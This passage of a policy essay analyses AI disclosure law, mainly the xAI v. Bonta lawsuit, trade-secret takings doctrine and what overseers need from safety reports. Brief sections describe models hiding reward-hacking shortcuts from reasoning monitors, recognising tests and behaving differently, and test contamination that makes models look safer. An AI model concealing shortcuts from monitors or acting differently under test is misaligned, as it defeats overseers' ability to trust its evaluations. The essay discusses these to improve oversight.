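- ***Zauderer* (1985).** This lenient test is for purely factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and must not be unduly burdensome. The original case upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" must mention that losing clients might still owe court costs.

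In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the intermediate test to an Oregon law on drug price disclosure. According to PYMNTS, the law requires companies to report revenue and pricing data for drugs that cost more than $100 a month or have risen steeply in price. The state may publish the reports online, but it may publish a trade secret only if doing so is in the public interest.

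The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, lost by two votes to one. The majority treated the reports as commercial speech because they give buyers information about particular products, and held that Oregon had a good enough reason to require them. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) objects that almost any fact about a product might interest some buyer. It argues that, under the majority's reasoning, a state could make Hermès explain how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag. The objection has some force, since the definition of commercial speech is now very broad, but a state still has to show that it isn't demanding more than it needs.

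PhRMA's property claim failed too. None of the *Penn Central* factors helped the association, according to the court's summary, reprinted in PhRMA's appeal to the Supreme Court (PhRMA, 2026). Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented in part, agreed with the majority on this claim. Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so no company could reasonably expect absolute protection there. Oregon had never used the exception against a drug company, and the judges were ruling on the law as written rather than on the loss of a particular secret.

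The majority also reasoned that drug companies work in a highly regulated industry and should expect new disclosure rules. xAI argues that this contradicts *Monsanto*, because pesticide makers were highly regulated and still won. That is partly right, but Monsanto won only for the years in which it had an explicit promise. For the earlier data, Blackmun counted heavy regulation against the company.

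The Supreme Court may settle the matter. Moreno (2026) reports in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that the justices asked the federal government in June 2026 whether they should hear PhRMA's appeal. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* lists two questions in the appeal, one of which is whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever have a reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets. If the justices take the case, their answer will matter to AI developers as well as drug companies.

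### What xAI says it would lose

xAI filed its lawsuit on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It made three claims. The law took its trade secrets without compensation, it compelled the company to speak, and it was too vague to follow.

xAI asked the court to block enforcement against it while the case continued (*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). It said its secrets were the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. A rival that learned the sources could get the same data. The sizes would help it see what it lacked, and the cleaning methods would show which data xAI thought most useful.

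The motion illustrates this with legal data. Most developers might collect rulings from the courts' own websites, while one also uses a less obvious source, such as the free legal site Justia. If that source improves the model, the developer has an advantage until its rivals hear about it. xAI also listed its precautions, including confidentiality agreements, security tests, and limiting dataset access to employees who need it. These are good evidence that xAI tries to keep the information secret, but no evidence about whether rivals already use the same sources.

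xAI argued that the law would do little for consumers, who care how well a model performs and not how its developer cleaned the data. Hattingh disagrees. Researchers and journalists can interpret the information for consumers, and they could use it to look for deliberately corrupted training data or to judge whether a model had already seen its test questions.

On 30 December, the day after it sued, xAI published its short summary. It told the court that it had done so as a precaution, that the summary revealed no trade secrets, and that California might well find it inadequate. The case was therefore about further details that California had not yet demanded.

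*Monsanto* suggests that it matters when xAI acquired its secrets and what the law said then. xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023, and the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Any secrets xAI developed after that resemble Monsanto's data from after 1978, because xAI knew the disclosure requirement was coming. For its earlier work, xAI had the general protection of trade secret law but no promise that California would never require disclosure. Hattingh thinks it would have been unreasonable to assume in 2023 that such a new industry would stay unregulated.

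xAI has two replies. Monsanto had chosen to hand its early data to a government agency, whereas xAI had given its data to nobody. And the tobacco companies won in Boston without an explicit promise from Massachusetts. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that the law's reach back to models released since January 2022 could strengthen the property claim. But only Grok-1 and Grok-2 came out before the governor signed the law. The claim is therefore strongest for xAI's oldest models, whose secrets have probably lost much of their value unless the company still uses the same data.

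### Judge Bernal's order

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) gives a detailed account of the order.

California had argued that xAI had no right to sue because nobody had tried to enforce the law against it. Bernal found that xAI did have standing, meaning enough at stake to bring the case, because it had complied only in part and clearly did not want to disclose more, and the state would not rule out enforcement.

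Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had written about the AI industry in general and not about itself. The company said that differences between developers' datasets matter competitively, but conceded that many developers' datasets overlap. It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were unusual. Ninth Circuit precedent requires the owner of a trade secret to describe it precisely enough to distinguish it from what people in the field already know.

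xAI came closer to winning on speech. Because the law makes developers address the public directly, Bernal thought strict scrutiny would apply unless the summaries were commercial speech. Following *Stolfi*, he found that they probably were, since they help people choose between AI products, and he applied the intermediate test. He said it "strained credulity" to claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data. But he did not yet have enough evidence to decide whether California was asking for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood of success that a preliminary injunction requires.

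Bernal was less persuaded by the argument that nobody could tell what "dataset" meant, because xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint. He left some real uncertainties unresolved, such as whether a developer that builds another company's model into its product must describe that model's training data.

### Describing a secret to protect it

Under Bernal's reasoning, a developer that wants to protect a trade secret has to tell a court what the secret is. It may not have to tell the public, because courts can seal documents and limit who reads them. In its motion, xAI itself cited a court order that protects OpenAI's training data in a copyright case. The harder problem is that describing the secret precisely may defeat the developer's claim.

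Suppose a developer removes duplicate documents with a formula that rivals don't know. It can describe the formula to the judge under seal and show that it is valuable. But AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose only whether it cleaned its data and for what purpose. The statement "We removed duplicates to improve accuracy" would meet that requirement without revealing the formula, so the law would not take the developer's trade secret.

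The developer could instead claim that all information about its data cleaning is secret. AB 2013 would then certainly require it to disclose some of that information, but most of what it disclosed would be common knowledge. Patent applicants who claim broadly face a similar trade-off under *Amgen*.

The most promising secret for a developer to claim is the identity of a data source. If the developer has quietly licensed an archive its rivals haven't thought of, the archive's name is precise and valuable, and AB 2013 calls for the "sources or owners" of datasets. The developer must still show that a general description, such as "licensed legal documents", would not be sufficient. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's property claim would be much weaker if the attorney general accepted OpenAI's and Anthropic's vaguer summaries.

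California's best defence against the property claim is that the law requires very little detail, but a summary that thin is of little use to the public. If the attorney general announced that fewer than 300 words on all of a company's models were enough, California would probably defeat the claim but get almost nothing from the law. Requiring developers to name their sources would make the summaries more useful, but it would also give a developer with a secret archive a serious property claim.

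SB 53 mostly avoids this conflict by letting developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents. Hattingh and Sokhansanj both think the redaction clause makes the law safer from a property claim. The clause protects the law less from a speech claim, since developers still have to write and publish the rest of each document.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the proceedings in his own court. In its final brief, as Popular AI reports, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. That is plausible. Hegde and colleagues' study of patents suggests that inventors change direction after reading documents too thin to copy from. But it would make almost any informative summary a taking, and Hattingh thinks that a clue to a secret is not enough for a per se claim.

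California replied that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that xAI still had not identified a particular secret it would have to reveal. The state wants the lenient *Zauderer* test. So do Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summary to the ingredient list on a food package, and note that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing.

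The comparison to food labels helps California more on speech than on property. Food companies have to list their ingredients, but tobacco companies won a case about disclosing theirs. Food labels also don't usually name the farms that supplied the food, whereas AB 2013 asks for the sources or owners of the training data.

xAI says *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertisements. The non-profit's brief answers that the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in 2019, when it upheld a rule in Berkeley, California, that required shops to give mobile-phone buyers information about radiation. The brief also distinguishes *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies explain how they handled subjects such as hate speech. Those explanations would have revealed the companies' opinions on disputed political questions. A statement about where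 training data came from reveals no such opinion, and xAI can choose its own words.

Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting the state. The institute, which defends free speech, argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that give people accurate information about commercial products, because this helps them make decisions as consumers and citizens. On the other side, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group writing about the Oregon case, objects that forced disclosure often invades privacy as well as property.

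Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The question matters because AB 2013 does not limit a summary to the 12 topics it lists. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether to block the law for now, but the legal test the judges choose could largely determine the rest of the case.

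Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry strict scrutiny would also endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The property and vagueness claims could get AB 2013 struck down but probably threaten the other laws less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the non-profit supporting California, expects the state to win. He warns that even unsuccessful lawsuits do damage if courts keep suspending and restoring the laws.

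A Ninth Circuit decision from nine days before the hearing suggests that the court need not treat all disclosure laws alike. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and on financial risks from climate change. If the judges are more comfortable with facts about a company's own activities than with estimates of future risk, AB 2013 is in a better position than SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risks. But California has a much stronger reason to require information about catastrophic risks.

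### What a government could offer in return

A legislature can lower its legal risk by offering developers something in return for disclosure, as patent law does. After *Monsanto*, the most important conditions are that the developer knows the terms before it discloses anything and gets a real benefit that it could have declined.

**Market access** is the simplest thing a state can offer in return for disclosure, and California can argue that it already offers this. Hattingh explains that the state can present AB 2013 as a condition of doing business with Californians, which a developer can avoid by staying out of the California market. That resembles Monsanto's position after 1978, but the argument fails for models released before the law existed, because a developer can no longer choose not to release them.

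The Supreme Court has also narrowed this reading of *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), federal officials argued that raisin growers, by choosing to sell raisins, had accepted a rule that could require them to hand over part of their crop. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that selling a lawful product is not a special favour from the government, and he distinguished raisins from the dangerous pesticides at issue in *Monsanto*.

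A frontier model that could help someone make a weapon is more like the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*, while a small image generator, which AB 2013 also covers, is closer to the harmless raisins in *Horne*. But danger alone may not be enough for a state to win, since Massachusetts lost its case over cigarettes even though its law applied only to companies that sold tobacco there. The closest match to *Monsanto* would be a law that required frontier developers to submit safety data to get a licence. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a licence.

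**A liability safe harbour** would protect developers from certain lawsuits if they published specified information. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill in June 2025 that would do this for some civil claims over the use of AI by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, developers would have to publish documents about how the model works and how they instruct it to behave.

Offering a safe harbour in exchange for disclosure fits *Monsanto* well, because a developer that refused would keep its secrets and face the same lawsuits as before. A developer would accept only if the protection were worth more than the secret. If the safe harbour saved it an expected \$50 million in legal costs, it would publish test results whose disclosure cost it \$5 million, but not a training technique whose disclosure cost it \$240 million. People harmed by the model would bear part of the cost,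 because they would lose some of their right to sue.

Registration could be voluntary, with some advantage for developers that signed up, such as eligibility for government contracts. Because a developer could choose not to register, its property claim would be weak. But a legislature that promises to keep information confidential may have to pay if it later withdraws the promise. The claim in *Monsanto* depended on such a promise. SB 53 already exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests. If California repealed that exemption, a developer could argue that the state had to compensate it before publishing trade secrets in reports it had already filed. Legislators could reduce the problem by stating at the start when confidentiality will end.

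**Exclusive rights in submitted data** come closest to a patent, and the 1978 pesticide law is a working model. A company that registered a new active ingredient got ten years in which rivals could not rely on its data without permission. Rivals that relied on other data within 15 years of its submission had to offer to pay, and an arbitrator set the price if the two sides could not agree. The public could read the health and safety results, but the law generally kept manufacturing processes confidential.

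Suppose an AI regulator requires every frontier developer to prove that its test for biological weapons risk is reliable. One laboratory spends \$40 million on a study that validates such a test, then publishes the study. Four rivals want to rely on it instead of running their own. If all five share the cost equally, each rival pays \$8 million and the laboratory recovers \$32 million. Outside scientists can read the study for free. This scheme would satisfy *Monsanto* almost exactly, and it would reward safety research that a developer might otherwise keep secret or not do.

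A regulator can make a rival pay for relying on a developer's safety study by refusing the rival's application until it pays. This would not work for a training recipe, because a rival that read the recipe could use it in its own data centre without applying to anyone. To protect the recipe after publication, the developer would need a right like a patent.

California may be able to make a developer publish a training technique, if it pays compensation when the Fifth Amendment requires it, but only Congress could give the developer a patent-like right in return. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that banned boatbuilders from copying a rival's hull by making a mould from it. The hull design was public and unpatented, and the justices held that only federal law could stop others from copying it. The Court had upheld state trade secret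 laws in *Kewanee* because they protect information that is still secret.

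## What safety oversight needs to know

A government that can compel disclosure, or offer something in return for it, still has to decide what to ask for. Premise 4 is that a rule modelled on patent law would cover the right information. Patent disclosure is meant for readers who want to build the invention, but an overseer wants to know whether a model is safe and whether its developer is telling the truth about it.

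A hospital that buys one of Harshaw's radiation detectors doesn't need to know how slowly the crystal cooled. It can check the detector's reading against a source of known strength. If the reading is wrong, the cooling schedule might help an engineer find out why, but the hospital already knows not to rely on the detector. The hospital can verify the detector this way without replicating it, which would mean growing the crystal again from the specification.

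### Nine kinds of information

The table rates nine kinds of information about a frontier model. The ratings are rough judgements for the case where the developer publishes each item in full.

| Information | Use to a competitor | Use to an overseer | Danger of publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | High: saves design experiments | Low | Low |
| Total training compute | Low: hints at cost and efficiency | Medium: shows which rules apply | Very low |
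| Data mixture | High: expensive to find by experiment | Medium: shows whether hazardous material went in | Low |
| Weights | Very high: a working copy | High: allows any test | High: nobody can recall them |
| Test tasks | Low | High: show what the developer measured | High for weapons tasks, otherwise low |
| How hard testers tried | Low | High: shows what a low score means | Low, unless it reveals a way past the safeguards |
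| Results | Low | High | Low |
| Thresholds for action | Very low | High: allow a check on the developer's decision | Very low |
| Incidents | Low | High: show what the tests missed | High until the developer fixes the fault |

An enabling description of the whole model would have to include the architecture and the data mixture, which help competitors a great deal and overseers much less. Someone who knows how many layers a model has still can't tell whether it would help design a weapon. Overseers sometimes do need to know something about the architecture or data, but they can usually find it out by asking a narrow question. If a new architecture lets a model reason in strings of numbers instead of readable text, the people who monitor its reasoning need to know, and a yes-or-no answer would be enough. An overseer may also want to know whether the developer removed papers on dangerous viruses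 from the training data, but not what share of the data was Python code.

Competitors and overseers would both want the model weights. Private access for a few testers, or a confidential deposit, would let overseers run any test without giving everyone else a working copy.

A rival would learn little about how to build a model from test tasks, testers' effort, results, thresholds and incidents, though it might pick up a good testing method. A patent specification normally leaves out all of this information, so Premise 4 is mostly false for a rule modelled on enablement. A legislature could still get what overseers need by asking for different information.

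*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists subjects on which the public lacks information, including how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their pre-release testing, and the effects of models in use. A patent specification that taught readers to build the model would partly cover data acquisition but almost none of the other subjects.

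Tschider's *Beyond the "Black Box"*, a 2021 article in the Denver Law Review, distinguishes secrecy about the algorithm, about its design and about the system around it. Even the developers may be unable to explain how the algorithm reaches a decision. But they do know what data they chose, what goal they set and how they responded to early failures, and Tschider thinks these choices matter more for safety than an explanation of the algorithm would.

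Her argument is strongest for the systems she mostly discusses, such as medical devices and hiring software, where a poor choice of data can directly harm the people it leaves out. Design choices are a weaker guide to whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack. But her third category is very useful for frontier models. Weights that are fairly safe behind filters and account checks can be dangerous without them, so an overseer needs to know about the system as well as the model.

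### Checking a safety test

Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 5% of attempts at a dangerous laboratory task, and concludes that the model is safe to release. An outsider can't judge that conclusion without knowing whether the developer tested the model alone or the finished product with its filters on, and how many attempts a criminal would get.

If a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

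$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a probability of success of $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 64% for 20 and more than 99% for 100. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a criminal may not be able to tell which attempt succeeded. Still, two honest testers could report 5% and 64% for the same model, and readers would need to know the number of attempts to reconcile the figures.

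Elicitation is testers' term for getting a model to perform at its best. It includes giving the model tools, more time or better instructions, and sometimes training it further so that it stops refusing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and independent external testing, so a large developer can evidently report on both. How useful such sections are depends on whether they give enough detail for a reader to repeat the work.

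Readers also need to know the sample size, even when a test finds nothing wrong. If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ randomly chosen prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. If 300 prompts produce no harmful answers, the rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests.

A reader with access to the model could check the laboratory's claim if its report included:

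- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the tasks, or a fair sample of them, and the rules for scoring answers
- the number of attempts, the tools, and the limits on time and computing
- the scores of human experts on the same tasks
- the score that would have stopped the release, and the date on which the developer chose it

The date matters because a developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always pass. None of these details would help a rival train a model.

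A law that named particular tests would soon be out of date. METR's researchers have found that models' abilities in AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A legislature could instead require developers to disclose the details above for whichever tests they rely on. Even an honest report is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

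### How publishing a test can spoil it

Publishing every task would make a test easy to check, but only for a while. Web crawlers copy the questions and answers, and later models train on them. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen them before, and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. The memorised questions add 25 percentage points to its score and the rest add 0.4 × 75 = 30, for a total of 55%.

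If test questions that measure dangerous knowledge leak, later models look more dangerous than they are, which is a nuisance but errs on the side of caution. But a leak of questions that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests makes later models look safer than they are. A developer might train its model on the 500 published requests, deliberately or by accident, and the model might refuse those but still answer other harmful requests.

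Some test tasks are dangerous in themselves. For example, a good question about making a virus more infectious, together with its marking scheme, would teach the reader something about how to do it.

Test designers can avoid much of this by publishing a sample of the tasks and giving the rest to an independent tester. They can also publish a hash of the full set beforehand, so that anyone who later receives the questions can confirm that nobody swapped hard ones for easy ones. Once a test becomes too easy to be useful, its designers can release all the harmless questions so that outsiders can judge the old results.

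### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which it would normally keep secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

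Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester looks up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

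METR calculated from the published figures that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). If a model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 50%, a year at the old rate would raise that to about 51%, and a year at the new rate to about 58%.

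That is useful to an overseer because if models are suddenly improving much faster, safety tests from six months ago may be a poor guide, and a regulator might want reports more often. A competitor can learn from the graph that large gains in pretraining are still possible, but not how OpenAI achieved them.

It is less clear why the change happened. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and spare computing all at once. If so, the steep slope reflects OpenAI clearing a backlog and may not continue. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have discussed it.

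Knowing each model's training compute would help settle the argument. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against it, which would show how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI did not publish the compute figures.

Outsiders can't verify the graph either. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which nobody else has, so readers have to take 13 numbers on trust. A shared standard would need a common text that no developer had trained on, and whoever held it would have to guard it like secret test questions.

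Pachocki hopes that developers will use loss to set common limits. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But loss measures only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

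In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on loss would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

OpenAI got no exclusive right in return for disclosing the record, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that publishing it did the company real harm. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which Kaplan described as responding in kind. A patent comparison would not predict this response. Developers may be willing to trade such information with each other, though two companies exchanging one graph each is weak evidence.

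### Reports of training mistakes

Developers could also publish accounts of what goes wrong in training. For example, a laboratory might penalise its model for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a grader without properly doing the task, and accidentally apply the penalty to what the model writes in its reasoning as well.

If developers penalize a model for shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning, the model might stop mentioning them without taking any fewer. Anyone who monitored only that reasoning would think the penalty was working well.

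The laboratory could describe this mistake in a page or two without helping a competitor rebuild any part of the model. An inspector who read the description would know to ask every other developer whether its penalties apply to written reasoning, and would not treat clean reasoning as proof of good behaviour. Other developers could avoid repeating the mistake. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes for much the same reason.

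Patent law would not produce a report of a training mistake, because a patent specification describes what works. SB 53 would not require one either, unless the mistake led to the kind of serious incident the law covers. Bommasani and colleagues favour a reporting system for harms that occur after release, but people can also learn from a training mistake before anyone is harmed.

If reporting is voluntary, outsiders can't tell which mistakes a developer has left out. A developer also has less reason to report an error if doing so could lead to a fine. A rule requiring such reports would probably work better if it protected developers who reported promptly from penalties for the error itself.

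### Withholding for security

Patent law deals with dangerous information separately from trade secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office lets defence agencies inspect sensitive applications. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at any one time.

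The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. More importantly, the person who benefits commercially from secrecy does not decide whether security requires it. Under SB 53, the developer makes both the commercial and the security judgement when it redacts a document, and the law sets no deadline for reconsidering either.

The Act covers only inventions in patent applications, so a laboratory that keeps a dangerous technique as a trade secret never submits it for review. That suits the government well enough while the technique stays secret, but defence officials may not know the technique exists.

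Secrecy orders have drawbacks even when they work. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 patent applications that the US government kept secret during the Second World War, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them. Hegde and colleagues found the reverse when patents became public sooner.

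A developer can sometimes warn people of a danger without publishing the dangerous part. Suppose a laboratory finds a mathematical weakness in a widely used kind of encryption. It could tell the government first, then announce which newer standards are unaffected, while keeping its method of attack secret.

Any organisation that read the announcement could start moving to the newer standards without learning how to attack the older ones. The organisation could not check the claim itself, but a government agency that had seen the method could. The public would then have the word of an agency with no product to sell, which is much better than the laboratory's word alone.

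### The case against secrecy

Computer security specialists have long distrusted the idea that hiding a system protects it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this distrust to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the design. Only the key has to stay secret, and its user can change it quickly.

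Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. An attacker may find a flaw even if nobody has published it. If outsiders can't examine the system, the people most likely to find the flaw may be the ones who want to exploit it.

The security profession's compromise is coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, waits while it prepares a fix, and then publishes. The delay protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the developer a reason to act. A transparency law could treat incidents the same way by requiring immediate notice to the regulator and a public account after a fixed period, which an official could extend.

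Part of Kerckhoffs's advice applies to frontier models. A developer can keep its weights, passwords and unused test questions secret, like keys, and publish its thresholds, general testing methods and the kinds of safeguard it uses. A safeguard that fails as soon as people know it exists is inadequate even if the developer never discloses it.

The comparison with software fails when nobody can issue a fix. A software company can repair a flaw and send every customer an update, but no update can undo the release of a method for making a pathogen. Nor can the developer of an open-weight model make people delete old copies. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only when people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. So the case against secrecy is strong for safeguards and testing methods, but weak for detailed instructions that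 could help someone cause mass casualties.

### Publication, confidential filing and audit

Information can reach an overseer in several ways, which differ in what they can establish and in whom the public has to trust.

| Method | What it can verify | Whom the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anything outsiders can repeat, or compare with other evidence | The developer, for everything else |
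| Confidential filing | Whether the full document is complete and consistent, and whether redactions are justified | The developer for the facts; officials for competence and security |
| Independent audit | Whether the tests took place, and whether repeating them gives similar results | The auditor; the developer for full access |

Publication draws scrutiny from the most readers. Within days, METR, gw and Raschka, none of them chosen by OpenAI, had all found something to add to its graph. But publication is a poor way to check what happened inside a company, and it doesn't work for dangerous material.

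A confidential filing can include dangerous material and trade secrets, as the documentation that European officials can demand already does. A regulator can use such filings to compare developers and notice, for example, that one has tested its model far less thoroughly than the others. But a filing alone gives the regulator only the developer's unsupported statements. A regulator that never repeats a test or asks for the records behind one is only reviewing documents, much as a patent examiner does.

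An auditor can go further and catch widespread misreporting by checking a random sample of test runs, which takes fairly little work and doesn't require training a model or repeating the whole test. If a developer misreports 100 of 1,000 runs, an auditor who checks 50 at random has less than a 1% chance of missing every false result. If only 20 are false, the chance rises to about 36%, so the auditor would need a larger sample.

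Auditing a sample of runs works only if the developer hands over a complete list. If the developer lists 1,000 good results and leaves out 200 bad ones, the auditor can't sample the bad ones. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can also favour one that asks fewer questions.

Readers of an audit still have to rely on the auditor's interpretation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph of the abilities of Anthropic's models over time. METR saw an acceleration, but the user thought a sudden jump with one new model family, followed by a smaller acceleration, also fitted the points quite well. Outsiders could not settle the matter because METR had not been allowed to share most of the underlying data. This is one forum comment about one graph, but any audit of secret evidence will have the same limitation.

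Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers publish information to clear standards and that outside evaluators check it, an approach they sum up as "trust but verify". They would also give legal protection to those who test models in good faith, since a company could otherwise threaten a researcher with legal action for probing its model. Kilic argues in *Into Uncharted Waters* (2024) that trade secret claims have become easy to make and hard to dispute, and can keep evaluators from the information they need. Like Hattingh, she wants a public-interest exception.

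Cofone and Strandburg suggest that developers of systems that make decisions about people first disclose error rates, which reveal no trade secrets. If the errors fell much more heavily on one group than another, the developer would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. A regulator could do something similar with frontier models. Every developer would publish its scores and thresholds, and a score close to a threshold, or a sharp unexplained change from the previous model, would trigger a confidential filing and then an audit, so most models would avoid that expense.

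Tschider would let the public do some of the testing. She proposes a new exclusive right, shorter than a patent's 20 years, for developers that describe how they built an AI system, what it is for and what risks it poses. The patent office would link to a live version, where anyone could enter inputs and study the outputs. Developers would keep archived copies, and the government could suspend the right if tests showed that the system was unsafe. Congress has adapted patent law before, in 1930, when it created plant patents and relaxed the written description requirement because breeders could not adequately describe a new variety in words.

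The live link is the part of Tschider's plan most useful for oversight, because it allows verification without handing over the weights. It seems to put trade secrets at more risk than she thinks, since other groups used R1's answers to train their own models. She considers the risk small because nobody could work out such a complex algorithm from its outputs. A host could limit the number of queries and allow trusted testers more. It would also have to keep the model's safeguards on for the public, so only selected testers could find out what the model can do without them.

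Publication, filing and audit can all miss evidence that nobody outside the company knows exists, and employees may be the only people who can reveal it. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that protecting whistleblowers can counterbalance trade secrecy, and gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his confidentiality agreements to reveal how Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. US trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who knows a safety test was badly done but has no reason to think anyone broke the law can't rely on that protection.
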